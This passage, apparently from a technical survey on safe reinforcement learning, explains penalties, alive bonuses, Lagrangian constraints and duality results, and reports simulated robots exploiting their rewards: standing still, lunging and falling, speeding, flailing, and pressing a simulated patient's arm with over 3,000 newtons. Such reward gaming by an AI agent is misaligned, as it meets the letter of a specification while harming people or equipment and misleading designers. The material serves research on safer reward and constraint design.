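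A bonus for states inside the kernel can therefore only lower the necessary penalty, while a bonus for states outside the kernel can raise it. The walking tasks give bonuses for both. Humanoid, for instance, gives its full bonus even when the robot is toppling and cannot recover. The bonus still discourages falling overall. It would work better if it stopped at the edge of the kernel, but designers rarely know where that edge is.

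The theorem covers a requirement that the agent never fail, but not a limit such as five falls per hundred episodes. In the earlier example with that limit, the best policy mixed the careful gait with the fast one. A fixed penalty makes the agent use only one gait, except at a penalty of about 6,667 points, where both gaits and every mixture of them earn the same and the agent has no reason to pick the right mixture. Massiani and colleagues prove this with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

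They also assume that the agent finds the best policy exactly, which an agent that represents its values with a neural network does not do. Updating its estimate for one state can shift its estimates for others, so a huge penalty outside the kernel can distort the values inside. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones do no harm in theory, because very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble.

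An agent also has to learn the dynamics before it can tell which actions are unsafe. Thomas and colleagues extended their proof to an agent that predicts a set of possible next states and plans for the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, and some action looks good enough even under this pessimistic plan, the agent picks a safe action. Unlike the agent in the proof, the algorithm they tested averages over several learned models, because planning for the worst case made the agent too conservative.

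### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest sufficient penalty in tasks that involve chance. In their setting, every episode ends in either a safe goal state or an unsafe state, and the agent doesn't discount rewards. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every state, a definition that still makes sense when no policy can rule out an accident.

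Their formula gives the reward for entering an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax penalty:

R̄ = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the diameter of the task, which is the largest expected number of steps to an ending, over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach one. C is the task's controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of different policies is compared at the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest such difference across all pairs.

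The formula makes the penalty large enough to outweigh anything a less safe policy could gain. Apart from the reward for an unsafe ending, the returns of two policies can differ by at most (R_max − R_min) × D. From some state, the less safe policy's probability of an unsafe ending is at least C higher. Any penalty larger than (R_max − R_min) × D / C is therefore enough.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain-walk of four states. From the start s₀, one action leads towards the unsafe state s₁ and the other towards s₂, which leads to the goal s₃. Each step gives a reward of −1. A parameter p sets how often chance interferes with the agent's moves. When p is 0, the moves are certain and the agent receives a total reward of −2 on its way to the goal. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is only −1, the best policy goes straight there, which is the sign problem again.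 The formula gives D = 2, C = 1 and a Minmax penalty of −2, and with any reward below −2 for the unsafe state, the best policy goes to the goal instead. As p approaches 0.5, the two actions become harder to tell apart, C approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit.

According to the theorem in the 2023 paper, every best policy is safe if the reward in unsafe states is lower than R̄ and unsafe if it is higher, whatever the other rewards are. The second claim is false, as a small change to the chain-walk shows. Suppose p is still 0 but the last step, from s₂ to s₃, has a reward of 0. The lowest and highest rewards are still −1 and 0, so the formula still gives −2. If the reward for the unsafe state is −1.5, the agent loses 1 point by going to the goal and 1.5 by going to the unsafe state, so the best policy is safe although the penalty is smaller than the formula requires. The formula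 is based on the longest route and the widest gap in rewards, and a particular task may have neither, so the penalty it gives is large enough but not always the smallest that would work.

The definition of controllability also needs fixing. If two different policies are equally safe, the difference in safety between them is zero in every state, so C is zero and the formula no longer works. Most tasks have such policies, for example two safe routes to the same goal. Even in the chain-walk, two policies that differ only in s₂ are equally safe, because the choice there has no effect. The paper sets these cases aside as irrelevant. A workable definition would compare only policies that differ in safety.

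A later version, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), replaces the exact formula with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method does so efficiently in every case. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the next version, concentrates on a practical rule. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as its penalty for unsafe transitions.

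This rule already appeared in the 2023 paper, as the formula with C set to 1. Setting C to 1 is reasonable for a deterministic task, but in a random one it can make the penalty too small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty then grows with each accident, as the estimated values get worse. The agent therefore needs accidents to reach the right penalty, and the theorem doesn't limit how many there will be.

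### Agents that act at random on purpose

Several widely used algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, reward the agent for keeping its behaviour varied. On each step they add to the reward α times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions and the weight α is called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem on finite penalties to these agents, again for deterministic dynamics and finite sets of states and actions.

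The original result doesn't fully hold under this objective. The best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α), which is never zero. It therefore sometimes picks actions that leave the viability kernel, and no finite penalty makes it completely safe. Suppose the agent has one safe and one unsafe action, and the safe one is worth 10 points more. At a temperature of α = 1, it picks the unsafe action about 45 times in a million steps, which gives a 4% chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 steps. At α = 5, it picks the unsafe action 12% of the time.

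A large enough penalty can still reduce the probability of every unsafe action below any level the designer chooses, and bring the policy arbitrarily close to the best one under a strict constraint. If the agent then always takes its most probable action instead of choosing at random, a finite penalty is enough to make it safe. Many researchers deploy trained policies this way. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

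An agent stops collecting entropy when its episode ends, so positive entropy works like an extra alive bonus. The 2025 proof covers the harder case, in which the agent continues after a failure and keeps collecting entropy.

Entropy can also make the most probable behaviour safer. Near the edge of the kernel, the agent has fewer safe actions to choose from and so can get less reward from entropy, which encourages it to stay further away. In a grid with a cliff along one side, agents trained at higher temperatures took longer routes that stayed further from the drop. Massiani and colleagues also trained Hopper with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more random disturbance of their actions but hopped more slowly. Some training runs at high temperature instead produced a robot that stood still and collected the healthy reward.

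## What can be proved about explicit constraints

With a fixed penalty, the designer picks a weight and finds out after training how often the robot falls. In constrained training, the designer instead picks an acceptable level of falls, and the algorithm searches for the weight that produces it. For the two-gait robot with gamma at 0.99, no bonus and a 1% chance of falling on each fast step, the cautious gait has a return of 100 and the fast gait about 201. A fall has a cost of 1, discounted like the reward, so the fast gait's expected cost is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.50. The cautious gait's cost is 0. Suppose the designer sets the limit d at 0.25.

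### How a Lagrangian method finds the weight

Lagrangian methods combine the return, the cost and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, built their training loop on this fact:

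1. Train the policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost J_c from the episodes it has run.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η is a small positive number.
4. Go back to step 1.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the agent finds the best gait in every round. It begins with the fast gait, whose cost is 0.2525 above the limit, so λ rises by 25.25 per round. After eight rounds λ is 202, so the cautious gait scores higher. Its cost is 0.25 below the limit, so λ drops to 177. The agent goes back to the fast gait, λ rises to 202.25, and the agent keeps alternating between the two gaits.

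In every round the agent still receives a shaped reward with a failure penalty, and the limit d doesn't appear in that reward. Unlike with a fixed penalty, the designer sets the limit and training finds the weight λ. If the fast gait's reward rises from 4 to 5 points per step, training raises λ from about 201 to about 301 while d stays at 0.25. Multiplying every reward by 10 would also multiply λ by 10 and leave d unchanged.

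Tessler and colleagues also let the agent train on a different cost from the one the designer limits. For a limit on a robot's average torque, the agent trains on discounted torque, which is easier to learn from, and the loop uses the true average only to update λ. They proved that training converges to a policy within the limit if, among other conditions, every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the limit. Their example of such a minimum is a robot that applies no torque, which satisfies the constraint but can't walk. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover how much reward the policy earns.

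The weight λ responds only to costs that the agent has already incurred. In the example, the robot spends eight rounds at twice the permitted cost before it changes gait. With η at 1,000, it would change gait after one round, but λ would then swing between roughly 0 and 250. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this delay as a well-known weakness of Lagrangian methods that makes them unsafe while λ is small and too conservative once λ is large.

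### Why some weight always fits

For any λ of zero or more, the highest value of L over all policies is at least as high as the best return within the limit. This is because a policy within the limit has J_c − d ≤ 0, so its L is no lower than its return. Each weight therefore gives an upper bound on what a constrained agent can earn. With the two gaits, the bound is the larger of these numbers:

- 100 + 0.25λ, from the cautious gait
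- 201 − 0.2525λ, from the fast gait

The bound is 201 at λ = 0, about 176 at λ = 100, and 175 at λ = 300. It is lowest at λ = 201, where both gaits give 150.25. Finding the lowest bound is the dual problem. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the true constrained optimum. In many optimisation problems the gap is positive, and no weight recovers the true optimum.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero here, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. So some policy must have an expected return of 150.25 within the limit, although neither gait does on its own. A robot can achieve this by picking a gait at random at the start of each episode, choosing the fast one with probability 0.4975. Its expected cost is then 0.25.

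The proof uses such mixtures. For each policy, Paternain and colleagues consider the discounted share of time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. The return and the cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are an average of theirs, in any chosen proportion, and its return and cost are averaged in the same proportion. The best achievable return, as a function of the limit, therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, and this property (concavity) makes the gap zero. In the example, the best return is 100 + 201d for any limit d up to 0.50. The slope, 201, is the weight at the tie, so λ measures how much return the designer gives up per unit of tightening the limit. If the designer allowed only the two pure gaits, the best return within the limit would be 100 and the gap would be 50.25.

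A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, so its gap may not be zero. Paternain and colleagues bound the gap in terms of ε, the largest error the network makes in representing a policy's action probabilities. For the two gaits, the bound is about 2 points if ε is 0.0001, but infinite, and so useless, if ε is 0.01. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in common use mostly output only the mean of the action, and sometimes its variance, so they can't represent arbitrary distributions. Such a network could not easily represent the mixture, which splits its choices between two very different movements.

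The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the agent must plan for the worst case. The gap in this example is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who trains for the worst case over uncertain friction or motor strength therefore cannot assume that a correct weight exists.

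### Why the right weight may not give the right policy

At λ = 201, the gaits score equally, as they did with the 6,667-point penalty in the earlier example, so the mixture that meets the limit scores no higher than any other.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this problem is common. In their example, an agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region. But if the designer gives the agent a fixed reward for time in each outer region, the agent either stays in one of them forever or spends half its time in the centre, unless all three regions give equal reward,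 in which case every policy is optimal.

They also explained why such ties are common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that never randomises, whatever the reward, but a constrained problem often has none. So when the best policy under a constraint has to randomise, the right weight must leave it tied with a policy that never randomises.

A designer who stops the Lagrangian loop and deploys the latest policy may get one that exceeds the limit or is needlessly cautious, because the policies meet the limit only on average over many rounds. One remedy is to save the policy from every round and pick one at random for each episode. This is easy with two gaits but impractical with thousands of large networks.

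Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the current weight λ to the policy as an extra input and keep updating it after training. λ rises while the agent is behind on a requirement and falls while it is ahead, and the policy changes its behavior accordingly. They proved that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1 and that the average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step can be from its requirement. In a test where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. For a safety limit, though, λ falls when a robot has a good recent record, so the robot will start taking risks again.

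Another remedy is to change the relative speed of the updates. Tessler and colleagues, like most researchers, update the policy quickly and λ slowly. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this with the reverse on a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent must choose the first action at least half the time. When λ was updated slowly, the policy kept swinging between always and never choosing that action. But it settled at one half, though slowly and with oscillations, when the policy was the slower of the two. The swinging seems to contradict the convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues. A likely explanation is that such proofs usually require the trained policy to change smoothly with λ, whereas here it jumps from one extreme to the other at the value of λ that makes the two actions equally good.

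Randomising also has practical drawbacks. The blog post notes that engineers may find it hard to justify a car that chooses its actions at random, because this raises questions of accountability. But in problems with several limits, checking whether any non-random policy meets them all is NP-hard.

The post also shows that the best action in a state can depend on where other episodes start. In its example, moving right from the left-hand state breaks the limit, while starting on the right leaves slack. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must never move right. If a quarter start on the right, it may move right a third of the time, and if half do, it may always move right. A limit on the average over starting positions therefore lets a robot take more risk from difficult starts by using the slack from easy ones.

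### Exact and inexact penalties

In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint, and inexact if the solution only approaches the constrained one as the weight grows without bound. For the two gaits and a limit of zero, a penalty per fall is exact, since any weight above 201 makes the cautious gait best. This agrees with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues on finite penalties. For a limit of 0.25, the penalty isn't exact, because it also applies to the falls that the designer was willing to allow.

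A designer could instead penalise only the excess over the limit, by subtracting μ × max(0, J_c − 0.25) from the return. This penalty is exact, since the best policy for any μ above 201 is a mixture with a cost of exactly 0.25. If the designer subtracts half of μ times the squared excess, the penalty becomes inexact and the best policy exceeds the limit by 201/μ. Its cost is 0.35 when μ is 2,010 and 0.26 when μ is 20,100, and no finite μ brings it down to 0.25.

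The difficulty with both is that J_c is an average over episodes, and a simulator cannot compute at the moment of a fall whether the average is over the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) penalises individual episodes instead. It adds the cost so far to the state, and once an episode exceeds its budget, the agent loses λ points for every unit of cost in that episode, including those within the budget.

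They proved that an infinite λ gives the best policy among those that never exceed the budget. Finite weights are enough for weaker requirements. If the designer wants at most a fraction α of episodes to exceed a budget of c_max, it is enough that:

λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄) / (α × c_max)

Here Ψ* is the best return without any constraint, and Ψ̄ is the best return of a policy that never exceeds the budget. For example, if these differ by 101 points and the designer allows 5% of episodes to exceed 10 steps on the ground, a λ of 202 is enough. The result guarantees only that the policy meets the requirement, and a less cautious policy might meet it with a higher return.

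Jiang and colleagues give a similar threshold for a limit on average cost, but it is infinite if some policy uses exactly the whole budget in every episode. Both thresholds depend on Ψ* and Ψ̄, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts λ at a chosen value and shrinks it by 5% whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the budget, down to a fixed minimum.

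Belouadah and colleagues combine a squared penalty with a Lagrangian weight, λ. The penalty acts as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, before λ has adjusted, and is zero when the cost is within the limit. They make the correction weaker where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy. They proved that adding the penalty does not change which policies satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Some policies that are only locally best also satisfy those conditions.

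### Limits on averages, probabilities, tails and single episodes

A limit on expected discounted cost permits very different behaviour. The following three robots all have a return of about 150 and a cost of about 0.25:

- The first chooses a gait at random for the whole episode. It falls in about half of its episodes and never in the others.
- The second chooses a gait at random on every step, using the fast one a third of the time. It always falls in the end, after about 300 steps on average.
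- The third walks carefully for 70 steps and then switches to the fast gait for good. It always falls too, at about step 170 on average.

Designers who care about the difference need another kind of limit, such as one on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst episodes, which make up a chosen fraction of all episodes. The table shows four kinds of limit applied to robots that get up after a fall. The cost is the undiscounted number of steps a robot spends on the ground.

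| Steps on the ground per episode | Average at most 10 | More than 10 in at most 5% of episodes | Average of the worst 5% at most 10 | Never more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 0 in 90% of episodes, 100 in 10% | allowed | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| 0 in 96% of episodes, 1,000 in 4% | ruled out | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
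| 5 in 99% of episodes, 20 in 1% | allowed | allowed | allowed | ruled out |

A limit on the probability of a bad episode doesn't restrict how bad that episode can be, so the third robot meets it despite sometimes spending 1,000 steps on the ground. The second robot meets a limit on the average, which doesn't restrict how steps on the ground are distributed across episodes. A CVaR limit of 10 implies both of the other limits, because if the worst 5% of episodes average at most 10 steps, no more than 5% can exceed 10, and the overall average can't exceed 10 either. An occasional episode can still exceed 10 steps if the rest of the worst 5% are low enough to keep their average within the limit.

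*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the strictest kind of constraint with an agent that can go left for 1 point of reward and 1 unit of damage, or go right and finish. Under a limit of 5 units in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under a limit of 5 units on average, the paper's optimal policy goes left with a probability of 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 points on average, but with the second, about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage and about 2% exceed 20. The average limit gives the agent no incentive to avoid this variation, though going left exactly five times would also satisfy it.

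To respect a limit in every episode, an agent has to know how much of its budget is left. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with an infinite penalty once the budget has run out. Any policy that avoids the infinite penalty keeps every episode within the limit. An ordinary reward can thus enforce the strictest of the four limits, with no λ to adjust. In practice the penalty has to be finite. According to the paper, a large one usually approximates the strict solution well but may fail to in some settings.

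*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the budget but uses a bounded penalty. It assigns a potential to each budget level and penalises the agent by the change in potential on each step. As in potential-based shaping, the changes cancel over time, so the total penalty depends only on the first and last budget levels. Bounding the penalty allows a proof of how far the agent's reward and cost can stray while it learns, but the guarantee for every episode is lost.

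Wachi and colleagues proved that, if costs are never negative, a budget for the whole episode that must hold with certainty is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to what remains of the budget. They found that algorithms designed to be safe during training mostly limit the cost of each step, while those that limit total cost usually aim for safety only after training has converged. They also note that stricter limits usually reduce the reward.

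Even a limit on every episode can be weak if the designer discounts the cost. Suppose the discounted cost of falls may not exceed 0.25 in any episode of the two-gait task. A fall at step 139 or later has a discounted cost below 0.25, so the robot can walk carefully for 138 steps and then use the fast gait until it falls. It then falls in every episode without exceeding the limit. Without discounting, the same limit would rule out the fast gait.

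### The case for specifying safety separately

The two gaits support Ray and colleagues' claim that a designer cannot check before training which penalty weight will meet a safety requirement. Every weight below 201 gives a cost of 0.50, and every weight above it gives 0. A designer who wants a cost of 0.1 and one who wants 0.4 both need a weight of exactly 201, but training with that weight may not produce the policy either of them wants. Calculating the weight also requires the return and fall rate of both gaits, which designers learn only by training.

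Their second argument is that a fixed weight, even one that leads to a safe final policy, doesn't keep the agent within its limits during training. This is true, but the basic Lagrangian loop doesn't either, as the eight rounds over the limit show. Ray and colleagues say that constraints solve this problem when combined with exploration that satisfies them, so the solution depends heavily on achieving such exploration.

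Ray and colleagues also appeal to engineering practice. Safety engineers identify hazards and keep the system away from them, which amounts to constraining its behaviour. The researchers therefore reject methods that rely only on statistics of a single reward, such as its variance or its worst outcomes, because these combine task performance and safety in one measure.

Defenders of a single reward can reply with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. If that is right, expressing a safety requirement also means finding the right reward. The zero-duality-gap theorem partly supports this view. For every limit that meets the theorem's conditions, some weight makes the best constrained policy one of the optimal policies for the weighted reward.

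But the ties show that the best constrained policy need not be the only optimal one. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, constrained problems cannot in general be rewritten as ordinary ones with the same states and actions. Some can be rewritten by adding information to the state, and *Saute RL* does this for limits that apply to every episode. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues therefore set out to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

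Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists, the designer may have no way to find it before training. The designer can, however, write down and check a limit such as "at most five falls per hundred episodes". Ray and colleagues use the hypothesis to support their own case, arguing that if rewards can express any goal, then cost functions built in the same way can express a vast range of limits.

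Designers can also get the cost function wrong, and this objection is harder to answer. The Lagrangian loop does not protect against such errors, because the agent maximises r − λc and will cause any harm missing from c if doing so brings more reward. The multiplier λ will not rise in response, since the measured cost stays within the limit. Many safety researchers therefore prefer to learn what people want from human data instead of writing specifications by hand.

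Ray and colleagues see no conflict, since they expect such methods to work for costs too. They conjecture that safety requirements are easier to learn when what the agent should do is separated from what it must not do. They regard this separation as part of the problem's structure, and learning algorithms generally need less data when they can exploit such structure. They also expect agents to meet requirements more robustly when these are stated as constraints. They argue for both conjectures but offer no experiments on learned costs to support them.

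## Unsafe behaviour observed in agents trained on these rewards

The theorems on bonuses and penalties describe the best policy for a given reward, but training often produces a worse one. An alive bonus of the wrong size mostly causes this problem. The best policy can also be dangerous if the reward leaves out a hazard, which needs a different remedy because no bonus can make up for the omission.

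### Robots that stand still

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied the bonus for PyBullet's version of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained it ten times each with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, and left the bonus out when scoring the finished policies. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance but never stepped forward.

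Standing still isn't the best policy even with a bonus of 5, because a robot that walks without falling collects the same bonus and earns points for speed as well. The difficulty is in getting there. Suppose walking adds v points per step and a half-learned gait falls with probability q on each step. Leaving out effort, this gait is worth more than standing still only if:

q < v(1 − γ)/(γb)

With v at 1 and gamma at 0.99, the value in these experiments, and a bonus of 5, walking beats standing only if the robot falls less than once in 495 time steps. With a bonus of 1, it must fall less than once in 99 time steps, and with no bonus any gait that moves forward beats standing. A large bonus therefore makes the robot's first clumsy attempts at walking earn less reward than standing still.

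Reda and colleagues met the same problem when the policy chose target angles for the joints instead of torques. A constant set of angles is enough to hold the robot upright, so the agent finds that solution easily. They avoided the problem by first training the robot from a wider range of starting postures, without changing the bonus. They also cite two studies from 2018, one of them by Mania, Guy and Recht, in which survival bonuses caused certain algorithms to get stuck in poor solutions.

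The problem seen in these old results on simple robots persists. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Gymnasium's current Humanoid on a reward written by Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code. In all three training runs, the robot moved its legs rapidly on the spot and finished within 3 millimetres of where it started. At an earlier checkpoint, it collected about 4.7 points per step, nearly all of it from the bonus of 5.

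This robot seems to have fallen in most test episodes, even though it earned almost all its reward for staying up. Fu and colleagues describe it as neither walking nor falling, but only 5 of 150 episodes lasted the full 1,000 steps, and an episode of this task ends early only when the torso leaves its healthy range. The movement was also rough, with joint accelerations 46% higher than those of the walking robot they trained with their own method.

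In some tasks, an agent maximises its reward by not walking. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simulated humans with up to 90 muscles and a reward of 1 minus effort. The 1 acts as an alive bonus, and no term rewards movement. The paper therefore adds limits on departures from a target speed, on joint torque and on the force of each footfall, which may not exceed 1.3 times body weight. Each violation reduces the reward the agent can expect from then on, as if the episode might have ended there. With these limits, all three simulated bodies learned to walk stably.

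A smaller bonus fixed the problem for Walker2D, and would probably have helped the Eureka-trained Humanoid if the reward for forward progress had been large enough to affect its behaviour. Neither a stricter definition of the healthy state nor a limit on falls would have made either robot walk, because a robot standing upright and still can satisfy both. The muscle models walked because their limits included a target speed.

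### Robots that throw themselves forward

Without any bonus, the robot in the 2020 experiment learned to fall forward. Falling produces some forward speed immediately, and a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk loses little by ending the episode. Reda and colleagues concluded that a bonus of 0 makes a basic gait too hard to discover.

In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a humanoid robot trained to reach a target lunged at full speed and collapsed on arrival. It had no incentive to slow down because nothing that happened after it reached the target affected its score. A four-legged Ant trained in the same way overshot its target and had to turn back, without harm. When the training objective instead favoured time spent at the target, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and stayed on its feet.

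Rewarding time at the target works like an alive bonus that the robot can collect only there. An ordinary alive bonus would also have discouraged the fall, as long as the episode continued after arrival. A constraint against falling also needs the episode to continue, because a simulator that stops on contact never records the fall that follows.

A bonus can also fail because the robot can't reach the healthy range. Fu and colleagues moved their reward to the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, but kept a rule that gave the bonus only when the torso was at least 1.1 metres high. The G1's torso is 0.793 metres high when it stands, so it never received the bonus and lost 10 points on every step, whatever it did. If a fall ends the episode and gamma is 0.99, a robot in this position gains 990 points by falling.

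Scaling the threshold to the robot's height, which gave 0.61 metres, fixed the error, and the robot then received the bonus 94% of the time. Increasing the bonus would not have helped, because the robot could not collect it under the original threshold. A constraint with the same mistaken threshold would also have failed, since no policy could have met it, but the failure would have been easier to notice because the measured cost would have stayed above the limit throughout training.

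### Robots that break a speed limit

Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with separate cost signals, includes versions of the standard walking tasks that have a speed limit. These versions keep the forward reward and, where the original task has one, the alive bonus. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above the speed limit (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024, *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The designers thus use the reward to discourage falls and a constraint to limit speed.

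*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) lists speed limits of 0.74 m/s for Hopper, 1.41 m/s for Humanoid, 2.34 m/s for Walker2D and 2.62 m/s for Ant. The limits apply only to forward speed for Hopper and Walker2D, but to speed in any direction for Ant and Humanoid. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, so a robot may exceed the speed limit on up to 2.5% of the steps in a full episode.

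*Stochastic Decision Horizons* also tested its approach on these tasks. The table compares MPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, with the paper's modified version, which accounts for violations. Each figure is an average over five training runs of a million steps.

| Robot | Return without the constraint | Steps over the speed limit | Return with the constraint | Steps over the speed limit |
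|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 8,654 | 979 | 2,021 | 1.6 |
| Hopper | 1,643 | 410 | 1,293 | 0.2 |
| Ant | 1,136 | 254 | 829 | 1.3 |
| Humanoid | 2,395 | 1.2 | 2,683 | 0.3 |

Without the constraint, Half Cheetah broke the speed limit almost all the time. Its return implies an average speed of at least 8.7 m/s. The constrained version earned 77% less, partly because this algorithm is cautious. Another constrained agent in the same paper earned a return of 2,608 with a cost of 0.2. The best constrained return the paper quotes from ten million steps of training is 3,337, which is still 61% below the unconstrained return.

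The other robots lost much less, partly because of the alive bonus. Half Cheetah has no bonus, so its return depends almost entirely on speed. A Hopper that moves at exactly 0.74 m/s for a whole episode earns about 740 points for speed and 1,000 from the alive bonus. The best Hopper after ten million steps scored 1,716, close to this maximum of 1,740. The large bonus keeps the return high even though the speed limit slows the robot considerably.

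A million steps is also too short for some of these agents to learn the task well. On Ant, one constrained agent earned 2,779, more than twice as much as the unconstrained agent in the table. That difference reflects how quickly the algorithms learn, so it doesn't show how much reward an agent loses by acting safely. Humanoid's cost is low for a similar reason. Li and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they compared with their own could make it walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so a cost near zero on this task is weak evidence that an algorithm respects constraints.

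The exact cost limit matters little in most of these tasks. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that changing it hardly changed the return. A Hopper that moved at 3 m/s instead of 0.74 for 25 steps would earn about 57 extra points, or 3% of its maximum. Occasional speeding therefore gains a robot very little in these tasks, although constant speeding gains it a great deal.

A larger alive bonus would not have slowed the robots down. They collect it at any speed, so it discourages speeding only to the extent that speeding makes them fall. Redefining the healthy state to exclude speeding could have worked. The episode would then end on the first step above the speed limit and the robot would lose all its later reward, but the designer could no longer allow 25 steps of speeding.

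The separate constraint worked for the agents in the table, but some constrained algorithms still break the limit. In the same experiments, a Lagrangian version of MPO averaged 77 steps over the speed limit on Hopper and 48 on Half Cheetah. *SGPC* (2026) reports an average of 33 for another Lagrangian method on Hopper, where the limit was 15.

The cost in these tasks is a crude measure of danger. A Hopper incurs the same cost for a step at 0.75 m/s as for one at 5 m/s. Because the cost is summed over the episode, a robot that sprints and falls within 25 steps also stays within the limit. Losing the alive bonus and other reward discourages this, so the speed constraint still relies on the reward to prevent falls.

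In Half Cheetah, an agent can earn its reward by sliding along on its back, and it incurs no cost for this if it stays below the speed limit. A bonus for every step would not discourage the behaviour, since episodes never end early. The designer would have to add a test of the torso's angle, or a cost for contact between the back and the floor.

Newer benchmarks include costs of this kind. One by Gu and colleagues also counts falls and joints that exceed their limits. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) includes costs for rising above a set height and for touching the ground with a restricted limb.

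### Harm to people and machines

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that use language models to write rewards, scoring the trained agents by each benchmark's own reward. Two authors also watched recordings and rated how natural the movements looked. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural, with some robots flailing wildly.

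There were only two raters, and both belonged to the research team, so they were not impartial. But the team also wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies. An agent can therefore earn such rewards without anything that looks like walking or crawling, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward and not only in how the agents learned. HumanoidBench multiplies its walking reward by a stability term instead of adding a stability bonus, and this did not prevent the problem.

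Another agent in the study was trained to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. It scored well on the task's reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of a 300 kg load. The agent scored low on a separate reward in the same benchmark that was based on human preferences.

A limit on contact force would address the hazard to the patient directly, whereas no bonus for the robot's own posture would have protected them. An international technical specification for robots that work beside people already lists force limits for parts of the body. Watching the robot is a poor substitute for such limits. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated with the benchmark scores at only 0.36 on these care tasks, compared with 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks. The paper suggests that quantities such as contact force are hard to judge from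 video.

Wear on the robot is another hazard that the standard reward largely ignores. Fu and colleagues tried to reduce it by adjusting penalties on joint movement during training. After 2.6 million steps, their Humanoid's joint accelerations were 26% lower than those of an agent trained on the task reward alone, but it fell sooner, with episodes lasting 74 steps instead of 127. A designer who wanted to prevent both wear and falls could set a separate limit for each, and would then see during training whether the agent was meeting one at the expense of the other.

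### Cars that choose the cheaper accident

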